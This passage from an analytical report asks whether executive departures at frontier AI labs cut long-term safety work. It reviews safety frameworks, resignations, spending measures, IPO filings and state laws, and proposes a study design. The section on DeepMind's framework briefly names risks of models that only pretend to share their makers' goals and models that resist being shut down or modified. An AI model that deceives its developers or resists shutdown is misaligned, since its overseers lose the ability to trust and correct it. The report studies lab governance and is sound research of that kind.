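The delay is evidence that a stock market listing does not always make executives more short-term. Anthropic's new shareholders have limited power to object, though, since the founders' company holds half the votes on general matters. Much of the benefit should also arrive with the next model, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety than that it is patient with slow research. Better security also protects revenue, because a competitor could use a stolen model.

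There is a little evidence about slower work. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched what it calls "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records goals it met early, including an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, which it completed in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The moonshots are better evidence of long-term commitment because they may never work, but launching a project costs much less than funding it for five years.

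Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He hopes competitors will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not, or has no real choice. He also thinks even the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate", which would make them a poor reason to speed up the race to superintelligence.

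### Two resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises as well as from AI, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic says that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards, so the resignation does not count as executive turnover.

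The resignation was not clearly a protest either. Sharma left 15 days before Version 3.0 took effect and may have known it was coming, but did not mention any particular cut or decision in the letter. There is also no sign that Sharma reduced the team's long-term work before leaving.

Jacob Coxon, another researcher, resigned in September and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry, so it is closer to a protest against building the technology than to a protest against a cut to safety work at Anthropic.

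Hubinger's reply is a reason not to treat low turnover as a sign that safety leaders are satisfied. A leader who thinks a lab is unprepared can stay because someone less worried might take over. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company now worth $1 trillion that is losing allies who helped build it. Disagreement over safety can therefore grow around a lab even when all its founders stay.

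### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for detecting and responding to dangerous abilities in its models. The first appeared in May 2024, followed by Version 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026.

Google DeepMind has expanded the list of dangers in its Frontier Safety Framework. By Version 2.0 the list included deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0 added the risk that a model might resist being shut down or modified, and a category for models persuasive enough to change people's beliefs in harmful ways, Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

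In Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders eleven months earlier, though the two standards differ in other respects. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis, judges the update an improvement overall. It mainly criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. An internal forum at DeepMind approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

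DeepMind's record looks steadier than Anthropic's, but a count of broken commitments favours DeepMind partly because it was more cautious about making them. In Version 2.0 of its framework, DeepMind had already said that whether it followed the framework might depend on other organisations adopting similar rules. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later, but had to break a well-known promise to do so.

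The framework also deals mainly with testing and protecting current and upcoming models, so DeepMind could strengthen it while cutting interpretability research. Without recent figures for staff or compute, it is impossible to say whether the growth Shah and colleagues described in 2024 has continued.

### Stable leaders and weaker promises

Anthropic's founders dropped the promise to pause while they were still in charge and apparently expected to stay. A lab can therefore weaken an important safety commitment even when no executive is planning to leave. This is consistent with the horizon theory, which holds only that an upcoming departure makes neglect more likely. But when a lab with many departures weakens a commitment, researchers cannot assume that the departures explain it.

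The simple model also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the change, which is that the benefit of pausing depends on what its rivals do. In the model, the benefit of a safety project is fixed. If rivals would carry on regardless, a pause might do the public little good, and even an executive with a job for life would reject it. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models, but whether or not it is sincere, it does not depend on how long Amodei expects to stay.

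The delay and the moonshot projects fit the theory better, but we would also expect them from this company if executives' horizons made no difference. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic opened. The founders chose one another, gave an independent trust a say in who sits on the board, and now control a very valuable company. At DeepMind, Google's profits can pay for research that a start-up might have to drop. Any of these differences in mission, ownership and wealth could lead to more safety work at labs whose leaders stay.

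Causation could also run the other way. Leike left OpenAI after executives repeatedly refused his team compute. A lab that gives its safety leads what they ask for will have fewer such resignations, so its low turnover may partly result from its safety spending.

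## How to test whether exits cut safety work

A direct test would require knowing how much each lab spends on long-term safety work every quarter and when each departing executive began to expect to leave. Outsiders rarely know either. They have to rely on indirect measures of spending, and a reorganisation can distort all of them. Even with perfect data, there would be very few cases to study.

### Measures of safety effort

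The broadest recent dataset is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The index draws on two other projects. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch tracks the labs' safety research, among other things, but its last update was in September 2025.

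| Measure | Who publishes it | Latest figures | How a reorganisation can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | Journalists, from insiders | OpenAI, 2023–24 | The lab starts counting monitoring or product testing as safety |
| Headcount | Labs now and then, and journalists | Google DeepMind, 2024; xAI, 2025 | A team that moves into other departments vanishes from the count |
| Publications | Labs, AI Lab Watch, Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Papers from the old team keep appearing for months |
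| Testing time before release | Journalists, from insiders | OpenAI, April 2025 | Testing that moves into training has no clear start date |
| Kept or dropped commitments | Labs, SaferAI, Future of Life Institute | July 2026 ratings | The promise stays in place but the people who carried it out move |

Compute share is probably the best of these measures for long-range research, but it can mislead when a lab is growing fast, so a study also needs the amount of compute that safety researchers get. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes a split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If a lab started there, doubled its total compute in a year and let the safety share fall to 3%, its safety researchers would have 20% more compute, but someone who knew only the share would report a 40% cut.

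In the same model, research goes faster as AI improves, so compute spent early produces less safety research than compute spent later. A lab might therefore have a good reason to save some compute. But this would look just like neglect until the lab used that compute for safety, and a departing executive could easily promise that the lab would do so.

Headcount is easier to estimate, but it depends heavily on how a lab divides its staff into teams. When OpenAI broke up Superalignment, the team's headcount fell from about 25 to zero, although many of its members still worked at the company. The best remedy is to track what named people work on, which is slow and needs help from insiders.

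AI is also making headcount less informative. Anthropic warns in its share-offering document that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A safety team could lose a third of its staff and still get more done, or keep everyone but lose the compute that its AI agents run on.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is automating the labs' own research. It describes researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively easy for companies to track, and suggests that outsiders could start estimating both from public sources. Labs could report both measures separately for safety work. The paper also suggests that governments collect compute figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would not help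 here, because the test has to compare a lab that lost an executive with one that didn't.

The number of days a lab spends testing a model is a crude measure of how well it tested the model. Automation may let a lab finish a month's worth of tests in a week, and a lab that spends a month may still skip the hardest test. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that it had not given GPT-5.5 extra training in dangerous tasks to see how capable it could become. Steven Adler accused the company of quietly dropping this kind of test in 2025. OpenAI explained that it had instead tested versions of the model without the usual refusals, which it considers appropriate for a model whose weights it doesn't release.

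Commitments are the easiest measure to check, since the labs publish them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger limit. But like the changes to xAI's framework, this is weak evidence about spending.

The index's overall grades are an unreliable summary of all this. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition in December. xAI's grade fell from D in that edition to F in the summer one, and eight of its founders left in between. However, xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Those changes may explain some of the fall, but it's unclear from the grade how much.

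### What the filings reveal

Studies of R&D cuts were possible because listed companies publish their R&D spending every year. Anthropic now has to do this too, but American accounting rules require only the total. A company can include safety research in that total, along with the cost of training its next model, and has little reason to report the two separately unless investors ask.

Investors may not ask about safety spending, because much of the benefit of safety work goes to other people. Nolan reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks to the business, including catastrophes that the company's own models might cause. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the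 public. A safety budget would fit naturally in that second prospectus.

Filings are more useful on pay. Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). The board also promised him and his sister Daniela further shares in 2026, some on condition that they stay and some tied to the stock market listing. Shares that an executive forfeits by leaving make an exit less likely, but they don't increase the stake an executive keeps after leaving. The shares tied to the listing reward an event that was only months away.

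Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give 80% of their personal shares to charity. This could make their financial stake smaller than it looks, or leave it unchanged if they care about what the charities could do with the money.

Nolan's list of the risks in the filing includes reliance on Amodei's reputation. That is a risk to the company's standing, and we can infer little from it about what would happen to a research programme if the head of alignment left.

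Stock market listings will also help date departures, because an American listed company normally has four business days to announce that a top officer is resigning. But the rule covers posts such as chief executive and finance chief, and often not head of safety. The announcement also won't show when the person first expected to leave.

The other labs will be harder to study this way. OpenAI has also filed for a listing. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to list in 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, but spending on a safety team of two or three people would be too small to see in its accounts. Google DeepMind's spending is part of Alphabet's.

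Figures that labs volunteer can be hard to interpret. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. Some of that money will pay for safety research, but the total also includes work on curing diseases. It also doesn't measure what OpenAI spends on safety inside the company.

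### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is very little for these companies. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

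These laws should make it much easier to see when a lab changes its rules. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Researchers could then compare the dates of changes and exits at several labs. From 2028, auditors should also be able to say whether labs follow their frameworks, which outsiders currently have to take on trust.

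But an auditor could find that a lab had fully followed its framework in the same year that it closed its long-range research team, because the framework mostly covers current models. Incident reports can also mislead, since a lab that pays for better monitoring will find more incidents, and a rising count could mean that safety work is growing. The protection for employees may be the most useful part, because insiders know who refused a request for compute and when.

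SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework whoever is in charge, so the framework doesn't lapse when a chief executive leaves. The next chief executive can still rewrite it, and the law mainly ensures that the changes are public. The Future of Life Institute found that it was often unclear who had the final say. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

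Promises a company makes to outsiders should last longer than promises it can change alone. In October 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that it can't change alone. The memorandum required OpenAI's foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical website, reports that Paul Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, and calls that the bare minimum. Still, the memorandum led to the appointment of a director with a background in AI safety, which a voluntary promise might not have done.

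Anthropic's structure gives safety work some protection. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty will remain after the founders leave, but it gives the company wide discretion over how to strike the balance. Mowshowitz expects the company's independent trust to take control once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so a future board might run Anthropic well and still let slow research shrink.

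### A study design

A study that could separate a horizon cut from the other explanations might go as follows.

1. Choose the cases before looking at any budgets. Include every exit above a certain rank, even of people who had nothing to do with safety.
2. Work out when each executive first expected to leave, from emails, court testimony, job negotiations or the registration of a new company. Record the earliest and latest plausible dates.
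3. Record who controlled the safety team's staff, money and compute at that time, and who could overrule them.
4. Measure safety work and other research every quarter, from at least a year before the earliest date until two years after the exit. Keep slow research separate from release testing.
5. Make the same measurements at labs where no comparable executive left.
6. Check whether the successor restored the work.

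The second step is the hardest. Joshua Achiam's earliest plausible date, for example, could fall before or after OpenAI closed his team. A cut after the latest plausible date is decent evidence for the horizon explanation if the executive controlled the budget. A cut between the two dates should count as unclear. Whoever sets the dates shouldn't know when the cuts happened, since knowing would make it very easy to choose a date that fits.

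Executives with no control over safety work can serve as a comparison group. Fidji Simo ran products at OpenAI, so her expected exit should have had no effect on alignment research. If safety budgets fall as often before exits like hers as before the exits of executives who controlled those budgets, something else is probably causing both the cuts and the exits.

Comparing safety with other research guards against mistaking a general squeeze for a safety cut, and the comparison labs guard against trends across the industry. The estimated effect is

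(S₁ − O₁) − (S₀ − O₀)

where S and O are the percentage changes in safety work and other research, 1 marks the lab with the exit and 0 the lab without one. Suppose safety compute falls by 20% at the first lab while other research grows by 10%. At the second, safety compute falls by 5% and other research also grows by 10%. The effect is −30 − (−15), or a cut of 15 percentage points.

Chips that move from safety to capability research count twice in this calculation, but the error is small. With the 50/5/45 split, moving one percentage point of a lab's compute cuts safety compute by 20% and raises capability research compute by only 2%.

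People who move between labs cause a bigger problem. If five of a lab's 25 safety researchers follow their boss to a rival that also has 25, the first team shrinks by 20% and the second grows by 20%. Comparing the labs would then show a gap of 40 percentage points, twice the first lab's loss. Leaders also move to rivals, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, so the comparison group should leave out labs that hired the departing executive or many of the team.

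Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the obvious comparison labs. Comparing changes in safety work at each lab removes constant differences between them, such as Google's wealth, but not the effect of a new rival model that hurts only one lab.

### How many exits would be enough

A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group, here exits and comparison cases:

n = 16σ² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the changes in safety budgets, or how much they normally vary, and Δ is the smallest cut the study should be able to detect. The factor of 16 gives the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real cut of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25% for quarterly changes. Both that figure and the results are illustrative.

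| Cut to detect | Calculation | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 × 25² / 10² | 100 |
| 20% | 16 × 25² / 20² | 25 |
| 50% | 16 × 25² / 50² | 4 |

The rule underestimates the number of cases needed when groups are very small, so detecting a 50% cut would take five or six cases per group. Including tiny safety teams like xAI's also raises σ. If σ were 50%, detecting a 10% cut would take 400 cases per group.

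If safety and other research vary equally, subtracting the change in other research reduces the number of cases the study needs only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. If they are also independent, subtraction doubles the number. Research budgets at a lab probably rise and fall together to some extent, but nobody outside the lab knows how closely.

The illness study found its effect with 60 cases from 23 years of American corporate history. Frontier labs have existed for much less time, and only a few of the people who left them since 2023 may have controlled safety budgets. The main candidates are Mira Murati, Jimmy Ba and perhaps Bob McGrew and Johannes Heidecke. A study with so few cases could just about detect the closure of half a safety programme, but it would need far more to detect the kind of 10% cut that Dechow and Sloan's followers have argued about.

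Exits at the same lab are not independent, so counting each one separately would overstate the evidence. All 11 of xAI's departed co-founders worked under Elon Musk, and most left soon after the same merger. Those who left in the same quarter also share a single safety budget, so one change in it would be counted several times. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases at each lab and r is the correlation between them. With 11 exits and a correlation of 0.5, that gives 11 / 6, so xAI's exits would contain about as much information as two independent ones, or as one if the correlation were 1.

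Researchers could get more cases by including smaller AI companies, or team leaders below executive rank who control a few researchers and some compute. These cases would be weaker tests, since a small company may do no long-term safety work and a team leader may have little power to cut it. For exits that have already happened, looking for documents would probably be more productive. Researchers would learn more about Murati's and McGrew's exits from the quarterly compute requests that OpenAI's leaders refused, together with the dates when the two first discussed leaving, than from a large sample of other people's exits.
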